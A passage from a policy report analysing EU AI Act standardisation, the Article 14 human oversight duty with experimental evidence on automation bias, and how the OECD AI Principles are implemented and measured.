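Version 1 makes fewer mistakes, while version 2 spreads them more evenly. Choosing version 2 saves 50 people with career gaps from rejection but harms 90 others. An engineer who minimises total harm would choose version 1, and one who worries about the worst-off group would choose version 2. Version 1 might also be indirect discrimination, since women take more career breaks than men, but error rates alone can't settle that legal question.

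Even then the team would not know whether either version is acceptable. It would have to decide how harmful it is to lose the chance of an interview, and whether it is worse for one person to lose ten such chances than for ten people to lose one each. It would also have to compare the tool with human recruiters. If recruiters wrongly rejected 12 percent of qualified applicants, both versions might look like an improvement, but recruiters' mistakes vary from one firm to the next, whereas a tool sold to many employers can reject the same person at all of them.

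JTC 21 could settle some of this by setting a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups, but the European Commission's criteria for reviewing standards make this awkward. The Commission says that a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and that its tests should be reproducible and give objectively verifiable results. It also says that a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements. A limit of 10 percent would be clear and testable, but it would also be an interpretation of the word "acceptable". A standard that only required the provider to set a justified limit would keep to the law's wording but leave the choice to the provider.

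### Who sits on the committee

Nobody outside JTC 21 can easily find out who makes these choices. The European Commission admits it has no official statistics on how many members come from companies, consultancies, public authorities or civil society. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not the expert's employer. The code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what, or for whom they work, when they use information from outside the official minutes.

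Corporate Europe Observatory, an organisation that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts.

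This figure doesn't disprove the complaint. The Commission doesn't give a response rate or explain whether "independents" include consultants with industry clients. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because drafting takes years and an expert whose employer pays for the time can attend every meeting. The Commission thinks a large role for industry is reasonable, since companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

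EU law provides for weaker interests to be represented in standardisation. Four organisations receive public money to represent them in all fields, including AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU funding a year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the group drafting the standards on quality and risk management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups |
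| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Follows the work without taking much part |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

According to a CEN-CENELEC (2026) presentation for committee officers, these organisations may take part in technical committees as observers and in their working groups as experts, and may comment on drafts during the enquiry and the formal vote. Only the national standards bodies can vote, so a union's expert can help write the draft on risk management but cannot vote on it. The Commission's evaluation of the system found that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of standardisation skills still hold these organisations back.

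The dispute over secrecy depended on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission concludes that it must disclose a standard once the Official Journal has published its reference. It concludes that it need not disclose drafts or minutes, because they have no legal effect and releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It also rejects using the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone working for an AI provider.

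In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their texts. She still encouraged the Commission to press these bodies for more openness.

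The Commission's legal argument is tidy, but it means that information becomes available when people can least use it. After publication, only the European Parliament and the member states can raise a formal objection, so an advocate for disabled jobseekers who learns in October that a standard does not address screen readers would have gained more from reading the minutes the previous winter.

### Whether a committee can standardise a fundamental right

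Some critics doubt that better representation would solve the problem. A committee can agree on how strong a ladder must be because everyone wants it to hold and engineers can test it. But whether unequal treatment violates the right to non-discrimination depends on the case, because a court asks whether the treatment had a legitimate aim and whether the means were proportionate. The version of the hiring tool that treats people with career gaps worse might be lawful for one job and unlawful for another.

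In a second 2024 article, on standardisation under the Act, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt described three ways standards bodies could handle such questions. The bodies could answer the questions themselves, although they have no democratic mandate to do so. They could look for an existing consensus, which one major standards body has historically done, according to the article, but where none exists this leaves the hard choices to developers and users. Laux and colleagues preferred a third way, "ethical disclosure by default", in which standards would prescribe a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting, and local stakeholders would use the results to decide what is fair in their own setting.

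For the hiring tool, this would mean publishing both versions' error rates for people with and without career gaps. An employer's works council could then argue for version 2, and a rejected applicant could show the figures to a lawyer. This division of labour works well where a works council exists and can interpret the figures. An applicant to a firm without such a council would depend on the employer's choice, so disclosure can't fully replace a legal minimum.

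The Commission replies to the critics that it has the final say over standards. It wrote the request, checks the result and can refuse to publish the reference, in which case it may consider issuing its own specifications. These safeguards ensure that someone with a public mandate looks at the text, but that person could still miss a value judgement inside a formula for measuring bias. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that officials sometimes do notice such judgements.

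JTC 21 is cautious about rights in its work programme. According to the Portail Qualité list, the committee is developing a document on impact assessment and fundamental rights, but as a technical report, which informs readers and sets no requirements. It has meanwhile published a full European standard on the competences of professional AI ethicists.

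## Human-centredness and the duty of human oversight

JTC 21 has not yet finished its standard on human oversight, the requirement that comes closest to turning "human-centric" AI into a legal duty. Policy documents use "human-centric" in at least four senses. It can mean that a system serves people's well-being, respects their rights, stays under human control or is designed with help from its future users. A system can be human-centric in one sense but not another. For example, a hospital program that ranks emergency patients might improve their health on average but give nurses no way to overrule it.

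### Four meanings in the EU's texts

The High-Level Expert Group on AI used several of these meanings within one set of guidelines. Krištofík (2026) collects the passages in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The group first committed human-centric AI to "the service of humanity and the common good". Later it associated human-centric design with "meaningful opportunity for human choice". Its glossary ties the term to fundamental rights and dignity, and adds consideration for the environment and other living beings. The Commission's Joint Research Centre chose the glossary definition as the most useful for policymaking after comparing glossaries in European and international policy documents.

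In recital 6 of the AI Act, the legislators put fundamental rights next to human well-being without ranking them. The OECD took "human-centred values" out of the heading of one of its principles in 2024, but the EU has kept its own term, "human-centric", in Article 1 of the Act. Krištofík notes that the term is not defined there.

| Meaning | Wording in the EU's texts | What it could require of a hiring tool | Main duties in the AI Act |
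|---|---|---|---|
| Serving well-being | "the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being" (recital 6) | Applicants and society are better off with it | None |
| Respecting rights | "respect for fundamental rights" (guidelines) | It does not discriminate | Articles 9, 10 and 27, for high-risk systems |
| Keeping people in control | "meaningful opportunity for human choice" (guidelines) | A recruiter can overrule it | Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk systems |
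| Designing with users | Diversity "at every stage of AI development" (Commission communication, 2019) | Recruiters and applicants help decide what it measures | None; voluntary codes under Article 95 |

Many software designers use "human-centred" to mean designing with users, but this meaning has the weakest basis in these texts, since a diverse team may still never talk to a user. Respect for rights and human control became binding, though only for some systems. The law also narrowed the idea of control. "Human choice" could mean the choice of the person a system affects, but the people Article 14 puts in control usually work for the organisation using the system. For example, a recruiter can overrule a hiring tool, but the applicant cannot.

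### What Article 14 requires

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

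The provider must also supply the system in a way that lets the overseers do certain things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The second and third columns of the table apply these to a hiring tool.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example | What an inspector could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong | A recruiter knows that the tool handles foreign degrees badly, and notices when it starts rejecting nearly all of them | Instructions, test results, alerts |
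| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | The screen reminds her how often the tool is wrong | Screen designs, training material |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 does not mean an 80 percent chance of doing the job well | Explanations shown next to the score |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | She invites an applicant whom the tool ranked last | Records of overrides |
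| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She halts the ranking without losing any applications | A demonstration of the stop function |

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The waiver could remove the second check where a false match may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

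According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions. They can decide how to organise their own staff and resources for oversight.

This division of labour leaves a gap. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that only providers have an express duty to enable awareness of automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether a recruiter has ten minutes or thirty seconds for each application. An authority could argue that thirty seconds is not "necessary support", though the Act sets no minimum time.

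Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing". An employer might satisfy that wording by having someone rubber-stamp each decision. The paper defines an overseer as someone who can intervene but whose involvement is not necessary for each decision. This definition is too narrow for Article 14, which also covers systems that only make recommendations to a human decision-maker. The article's two-person rule also makes human confirmation a condition of acting.

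### Evidence on whether people catch errors

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green challenged the idea behind such rules before the Act existed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 40 policies, or 41 in the final version. He concluded that they assume, without examination, that people can perform the oversight required of them, while the evidence suggests that they cannot. He also argued that the policies legitimise the use of faulty algorithms by giving a false sense of security.

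More recent experiments support much of his first point, but how well people catch errors depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions. They told the workers that the suggestions came from AI, but had prepared them by hand and planted errors in some. The workers caught 82 percent of errors such as a swapped digit, about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31 percent of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Workers with a less favourable view of AI did better.

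Workers who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions than workers who did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result in its discussion of automation bias. But these workers were no less accurate overall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. The extra effort made them more reluctant to intervene, which is harmful only where missed errors do more damage than needless corrections.

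*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested human oversight of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes programs itself. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers had told everyone that a pass did not guarantee correct code. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

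Feedback or practice may help. Participants fixed 28 percent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The size of this drop is uncertain because the second group is so small. The drop fits what one person told the researchers in an earlier interview, that once the AI was doing a good job, "I can offload this." If that is typical, oversight could get harder as systems make fewer errors.

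These results pose a problem for Article 14. The legislators want overseers to deal mainly with the risks that remain after testing and the use of good data, and the errors that get past those measures are likely to resemble the hidden defects more than the swapped digits.

### Training and experience

Article 26 relies on competent, trained staff, and competence helps. In the coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, although one group had only seven people and the other six. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced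 ones.

Training in AI did not prevent mistakes either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9 percent, and those given suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3 percent. All the doctors were trained and no group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether the training reduced the harm or whether the doctors would have done better alone.

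People can also do better with AI than without it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether creditors' court claims met the requirements for a judgment against someone who had not responded. An AI assistant that cited its sources raised their accuracy by 6 percent on average and cut the time they needed by over a quarter. This is a good reason to use the assistant, but it doesn't show that people can oversee it as Article 14 requires, because a person working with AI can be more accurate overall than one working alone and still miss most of the AI's mistakes.

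Overseers can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy West Point with the general public on an identification task. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the cases counted and the public in 9.0 percent, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong advice. Article 14 mentions only the danger of relying on a system too much, but a recruiter who routinely overrules a fair ranking in favour of people like herself also puts applicants' rights at risk.

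### Oversight in hiring

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The Joint Research Centre ran the experiment in 2023, before the Act was final. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, others had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" program that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

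The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair program than the discriminatory one. They followed neither closely, choosing the applicant with the much better grade only about 55 percent of the time, but the advice still changed whom they chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic program they discriminated against women. The professionals therefore passed on part of the program's bias, even though they had received a warning and ignored much of the advice.

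In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. This is a problem for any law that relies on an employee to protect people outside the company. The European Commission (2025) itself concluded that human oversight alone "is insufficient to prevent discrimination".

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports more hopeful results from a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the CVs themselves produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than those from AI matching alone, and more deliberation led to fairer results. The finding is another argument for giving overseers enough time, although searching for candidates differs from checking a machine's list.

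### How an authority could test oversight

An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button works or that an employee attended a course. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) warns that checklists of such items may not achieve the Act's aim of reducing risks. As an alternative, it describes observing overseers at work for a set period and recording whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override those outputs correctly.

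For the hiring tool, the employer could mix 50 wrongly rejected applications into the recruiters' normal workload and count how many of those rejections they overturn. It should also include correct rejections, or recruiters could get a perfect score by overturning everything. The result would depend as much on which errors the employer chose as on the recruiters' skill. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the same people would have looked like good overseers if tested on digit errors and poor ones if tested on errors of understanding. Article 14 also gives no threshold for "effective" oversight. The unfinished standard could settle part of this.

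Green proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the decision. The closest requirement in the AI Act is the Article 27 impact assessment, in which some deployers must describe their oversight measures but do not have to show that the measures work.

### Participation and benefit to society

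Article 26 gives the people affected by a system a right to information, but not a say. An employer could meet its duties to inform staff and applicants by issuing a notice the day before the launch.

Workers may have stronger rights under national labour law. Recital 9 of the EU's AI Act leaves that law intact, including the right to negotiate and enforce collective agreements, so a union could bargain over how an employer uses software to assign shifts. Job applicants and benefit claimants rarely have an organisation that can bargain for them. They depend on a voluntary code, or on employers and public bodies choosing to consult them.

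Recital 4 lists hoped-for benefits to society in fields from healthcare to biodiversity, but a provider does not have to show that its product delivers any. A hiring tool can meet every requirement for high-risk systems while saving employers little time and finding no better staff. Medicines regulators, by contrast, expect evidence of a drug's effectiveness as well as its risks. Requiring evidence of effectiveness would be excessive for most software, since buyers can usually judge its usefulness themselves. It makes more sense where the buyer benefits and somebody else bears the risk, as with software that selects welfare claimants for fraud checks.

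### Krištofík's criticism and Bryson's defence

With four meanings and two missing duties, "human-centric" gives a judge little guidance. Krištofík objects to this vagueness, and also argues that the term sets humans against machines and places humans above everything else, so that the environment matters only as part of the "human ecosystem". He reads this as a liberal humanist idea of the person as a rational, choosing individual, and thinks it prevents the Act from reaching its goals. Drawing on the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Rosi Braidotti, he wants law to treat people, machines and nature as parts of one network. This would extend protection to the environment and to non-human actors and, in his view, protect human values better.

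Krištofík's criticism explains some of the language but not the missing duties. The expert group's definition was thoroughly human-centric but still included other living beings and future generations, so the legislators could have accepted the environmental duties that Parliament proposed. Krištofík's alternative would also have to be translated into requirements, because a provider cannot tell from the idea of a network what it owes to a river or to another company's software.

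In *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2024) answers the charge that human-centred law is anthropocentric. She writes that human-centring now contrasts with centring on corporations or perhaps governments, and never really on machines. She argues that a machine has interests only if a designer chose to build it that way, so the law has no reason to protect those interests. She adds that human-centring in the United Nations' sense already includes sustainability and biodiversity, because human well-being depends on them.

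On this view, EU law is human-centred to the extent that it makes powerful organisations answer to people, regardless of how its recitals describe it. Bryson gives most of the credit to laws other than the AI Act: the GDPR; the Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms look for and address the risks they create; and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms. She calls the AI Act "almost an afterthought" but credits it with treating digital products as products that require due diligence, banning uses that conflict with fundamental rights, and making AI identify itself. She was writing before the final vote, and the adopted text requires this disclosure only for certain kinds of system.

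Bryson's test is more useful than another definition, because one can check whether a company had to change its conduct or compensate someone. However, her defence depends on good enforcement, and the three achievements of the Act that she lists do not include human oversight. She relies instead on the GDPR's right to a review of decisions made in an "entirely automated" way. An employer may be able to avoid that right, at least on its wording, by having a recruiter approve every ranking. A rejected applicant would then have to rely on Article 14 and prove that the recruiter's oversight was not effective.

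## How the OECD Principles are carried out and measured

The OECD adopted its Principles as a Recommendation. An OECD Decision binds every member that did not abstain, whereas a Recommendation, as the OECD explains, only creates an expectation that adherents will "do their best to implement" it. A jobseeker who suspects that a recruiter merely approved a machine's ranking can at least base an argument on an article of EU law, but the OECD Principles give her nothing comparable.

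Governments that adhere to the OECD Principles promise to promote and implement all five, and to follow five recommendations on matters such as research funding and worker training. The text also calls on companies that develop or operate AI to apply the principles, although no company signed it.

A government that does nothing to implement the Recommendation faces no penalty, and the text provides no procedure for complaints. The only check is a report on how adherents are implementing it, which the Digital Policy Committee, made up of member governments, must submit to the OECD Council. In 2019 the OECD planned one report within five years and others "regularly thereafter". In the 2024 revision, the Council asked for one within five years and then at least every ten years, so the second of these could come as late as 2039.

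The OECD (2024) put little pressure on adhering countries in its first report to the Council. It found that 41 of the 46 had a national AI strategy and three were writing one, but it did not name the other two. It named countries mostly as good examples and called those with difficulties "some Adherents".

*Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post about the 2024 update, defends the Principles' lack of legal force on the grounds that governments can adapt them to national conditions at a manageable pace. This is a fair point, since governments as different as those of Egypt and Sweden would have struggled to agree on binding duties. The post also says the OECD avoided the word "ethics" because its meaning varies between cultures, and preferred terms it considered clearer, such as "human-centred values" and "fairness". It is hard to accept that "fairness" is clearer, because people disagree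 about it at least as much as they do about ethics.

### Principle 1.2 in 2019 and 2024

Principle 1.2 includes dignity and fairness. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) reports that the OECD changed the existing wording of this principle substantially in 2024 and that of the other principles only slightly.

| Part of Principle 1.2 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Human-centred values and fairness | Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy named as part of this |
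| What developers and operators should respect | The rule of law, human rights and democratic values | The same, plus human-centred values |
| List of values | Starts with freedom, dignity and autonomy | Starts with non-discrimination and equality; dignity comes after freedom |
| False information | Not mentioned | They should address misinformation and disinformation "amplified by AI" while respecting freedom of expression |
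| Example of a safeguard | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| Risks the safeguards should cover | None named | Uses the maker did not intend, and deliberate or accidental misuse |
| How far the safeguards must go | Whatever suits the context and the state of the art | Unchanged |

The OECD kept every value in the principle when it changed the heading. The words "human-centred values" moved from the heading into the text, where they had not appeared in 2019, so comparing only the headings would wrongly suggest that the OECD had given them up. Dignity is still on the list. The OECD had told the Council that a new heading could reflect the text better, and that privacy deserved a mention because of concerns about generative AI.

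The wording on misuse is more exact than in 2019, when the Principles mentioned misuse only in connection with safety. Now the maker of an image generator, for example, should also consider how people might misuse it to violate someone's privacy or dignity, and a critic could ask to see the maker's list of possible misuses. The new sentence on misinformation is much vaguer, because it doesn't indicate how much false content a company has to deal with or how it should do so.

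The OECD arguably weakened the text on oversight. "Human determination" suggests that a person makes the decision, whereas a person can oversee a system that makes the decisions itself. But developers can look up what the new phrase means, because it is also the name of one of the expert group's seven requirements.

Two changes outside Principle 1.2 are clearer cases of narrowing. Under the 2019 text, a rejected applicant who wanted to challenge the result should have received plain information about the factors and the logic behind it. Since 2024, developers and operators should provide this information "where feasible and useful". The OECD also limited the bias that companies should manage to "harmful bias". One reason for this limit is that some statistical bias hurts nobody, but the company will usually decide which bias is harmful.

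### What the OECD counts

The OECD follows what happens to its Principles in several ways, all of which depend largely on what governments and companies report about themselves.

| Instrument | What it records | Who supplies the information | What the OECD checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of national AI policies | Strategies, laws, programmes and other initiatives | Government contact points | The entries, but not the effects of the policies |
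| Implementation reports of 2021, 2023 and 2024 | Strategies and examples of policies | Governments, largely through the database | No systematic test of effects |
| AI Policy Toolkit (2026) | Which measures a government has, with examples from other countries | The government that uses it | Whether the examples are relevant, but not whether they worked |
| Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | How organisations say they manage AI risks | Companies and other organisations | Location, completeness and working links |

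The database is part of the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a website that opened in February 2020. Twice a year, the OECD invites officials in each participating jurisdiction to report new policies. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions.

The 2021 and 2023 reports drew on this material. The 2021 report looked at how governments were designing AI policies and gave examples for the OECD's five policy recommendations. The 2023 report also covered new regulatory frameworks and gave examples of attempts to apply the values. For its 2024 report, the OECD also sent government delegates a questionnaire. Seventeen respondents chose the main opportunities of advanced AI from a list, and only seven did the same for the main risks. The OECD nevertheless wrote that "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks.

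The OECD concluded that evidence "indicates progress" on all ten principles and recommendations. For Principle 1.2, the evidence is a list of examples. Some are substantial, such as the fundamental rights assessment that Dutch public authorities must carry out before they use algorithms. Others are a Turkish quality label for trustworthy AI, a Canadian bill that had not become law and a Dutch ministry's investigation into the causes of discrimination by AI. The OECD described the measures on human rights and bias as primarily non-binding. Some governments said their main difficulty was turning the values into practical measures.

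### The AI Policy Toolkit

The OECD released the AI Policy Toolkit in June 2026 to help with this difficulty. Officials choose from six subjects, such as data governance or education, and mark each of a series of measures as "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented" in their country. The toolkit then finds example policies from other countries. Three language models screen each document for relevance, and OECD analysts settle the doubtful cases. According to the OECD's design document, *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, staff do not vet the policies for effectiveness.

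The designers tried arranging the questionnaire by principle but gave up. It was unclear, for instance, whether open data belonged under research or in its own chapter. Officials also wanted guidance without an audit or a ranking. They told the designers that matching a national plan to the OECD Principles was fairly easy but turning the plan into action was much harder. If officials can easily match almost any plan to the Principles, one can learn little about a plan from a successful match.

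None of the six subjects is specifically about rights or fairness, although the designers tagged each one with the related principles. A government that has set up an oversight body can answer "Yes" however few cases the body takes on. Officials who know that no such body exists tick the same box as those who do not know whether one does.

These would be serious faults in an audit, but the toolkit has a different purpose. A small ministry may learn more from a neighbouring country's skills programme than from a score. A launch post on the OECD's site predicts that within a year there will be concrete cases of countries that the toolkit has helped to move "from principle to practice". The post proposes to judge the toolkit by the policies it helps to shape, which again would not show what those policies achieve.

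### Company reports under the Hiroshima process

Companies have a separate reporting process. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. It then asked the OECD for a way to monitor the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the resulting questionnaire follows the code's 11 actions, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, and produced 25 reports in its first round. The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 organisations.

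In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 of the reports and surveyed people who work on AI. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one concentrated on specific models, and ten did some of both. Several marked some questions as not applicable. The reviewers found that this freedom in how to answer let very different organisations take part, from large technology companies to firms with fewer than ten employees, but made their answers hard to compare. They also found that preparing a report had internal benefits, such as prompting departments to coordinate. When researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested ranking or scoring the reports, participants objected.

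Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff verify that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance" of its report. The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list for giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to its report, but someone outside the OECD would probably have to discover the problem first.

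Version 2.0 came out on 28 May 2026 with separate questions for those who build models, those who build applications and those who use them. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it and encouraged them to do so by 1 September. On 19 November the OECD listed 35 reports for 2026, only about twenty of them from organisations that had made the pledge. SoftBank and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks had both pledged, and the rules require a report every year, but their latest listed reports dated from April 2025.

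*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, credits the new version with improvements but objects that a company could describe its risk management process without naming any risk it faces or explaining how it reduces that risk. For example, a maker of hiring software could report that it tests for bias without disclosing that older applicants did worse in those tests. The study recommends requiring companies to link each measure to a risk. Companies could use an existing catalogue, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which contains 72 subcategories of practices.

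### Why a count of policies does not measure a value

By 2026 the OECD's database had grown to 2,297 initiatives, more than double the number in January 2024, from more than 80 jurisdictions. The number of initiatives does not measure how fair AI is. The OECD wrote in 2024 that the wealth of initiatives showed governments' "commitment and continuing efforts" in implementing the Principles, but this is only partly true.

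A labour ministry that publishes a guideline on fair recruitment software, funds a research project on bias and holds a public consultation can report three initiatives, even if no employer changes anything. Another government that passes one law and enforces it against hundreds of employers reports only one. The count measures how active governments are. To find out whether hiring had become fairer, someone would have to compare how often qualified applicants from different groups were rejected before and after each policy.

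The numbers also depend on how people classify the policies. In its 2024 report, the OECD counted more than 300 initiatives on inclusive growth and well-being, about 290 on research, 400 on digital infrastructure and data, and more than 200 on skills. These add up to about 1,190, more than the whole database contained, so the OECD must have counted some initiatives under more than one principle. Many of the initiatives promote AI without restraining it, for example by paying for computing capacity.

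Giardini and Fritz had been matching 74 types of regulatory requirement to the OECD Principles. When the OECD moved its provision on risk management from the principle on safety to the one on accountability, they had to match some of the requirements differently. The share of requirements related to accountability rose by 8 percent, to 32 percent, and the share related to safety fell by 7 percent. These changes came from the new matching and did not require any government to change its rules.

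Governments could measure effects most easily where they use AI themselves, for instance by checking how often a benefits office's software flags innocent claimants. Few seem to do so thoroughly. Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI* (2025) reports that the OECD's September 2025 review of AI in government found that most governments lack the processes to measure its potential and actual effects as a whole. CADE's summary of the review, *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*, adds that weak monitoring makes it harder to detect risks. The review's chapter on obstacles, *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, notes that many of the projects were still experiments or pilots and calls for more monitoring.

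A few examples can make progress look more widespread than it is. In 2024 the OECD cited the public registers of algorithms in Helsinki and Amsterdam, and a British standard for disclosing algorithms, among its evidence of progress on transparency. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) later found that these were exceptions, since most countries commit to algorithmic transparency but few have formal standards or open registers.

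### What national strategies contain

The OECD favours national strategies as a sign of progress. In 2024 it found that most of them focused on human-centred values and fairness, among other things. An independent comparison by Faveri and Bhasin (2026), *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, had less favourable results. They searched for strategies worldwide and analysed 74 available in English, including updated versions. They coded each one for its goals, its methods and the principles it endorsed, and recorded the supporting passages.

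| Content | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI, as a principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity, as a goal | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI, as a goal | 59 |
| Respect for human dignity, as a principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Public consultation, as a method | Fewer than 30 |
| Laws and regulation, as a method | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights, as a goal | 23 |

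Nearly every government endorses ethical AI, but fewer than half of the strategies mention dignity and under a third make human rights a goal. Both findings can be true because a strategy with one paragraph on ethics and privacy could fit the OECD's description. The result depends heavily on how broad the category is, and a broad category makes it easy for governments to support ethical AI without specifying what it rules out.

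The comparison is also limited because Faveri and Bhasin recorded what strategies contain, not what governments did afterwards. A country may protect dignity in its constitution or other laws without mentioning it in its AI strategy. For example, the strategies of EU member states mention human rights as a goal more often than the Commission's does, yet the AI Act contains more enforceable rules on rights than any of these strategies could.

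### The influence of a definition

The clearest sign of the OECD's influence on law is still its definition of an AI system, which the EU adopted in the AI Act. The 2019 version covered only machines that pursue "human-defined objectives" and did not mention content. The 2023 version mentions content, so a chatbot that writes a poem now clearly qualifies. It also allows for implicit objectives and notes that some systems keep adapting after release. The Council of Europe used the same definition in its convention, and the OECD's blog post also lists Japan and the United States among those that have adopted OECD definitions.

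A common definition helps companies that sell software in several countries work out whether it counts as AI in each of them. Governments can agree on a definition without agreeing on what those companies owe to the people their software affects. EU governments also influenced the OECD's definition. Twenty-two of the EU's 27 member states belong to the OECD, and the EU takes part in its work, so many of the governments that put the definition into the AI Act had already helped the OECD adopt it.

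The evidence that the values influenced policy is weaker. The OECD reports that the United Kingdom and Israel based their own AI principles on its text, but those principles are not binding either. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye say they used the Principles in their national strategies. The Principles may well have helped officials there decide which subjects to cover. But the EU's expert group had already published a similar list, so references to transparency and accountability in a national strategy could come from either list or from neither.

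## What principles change in organisations

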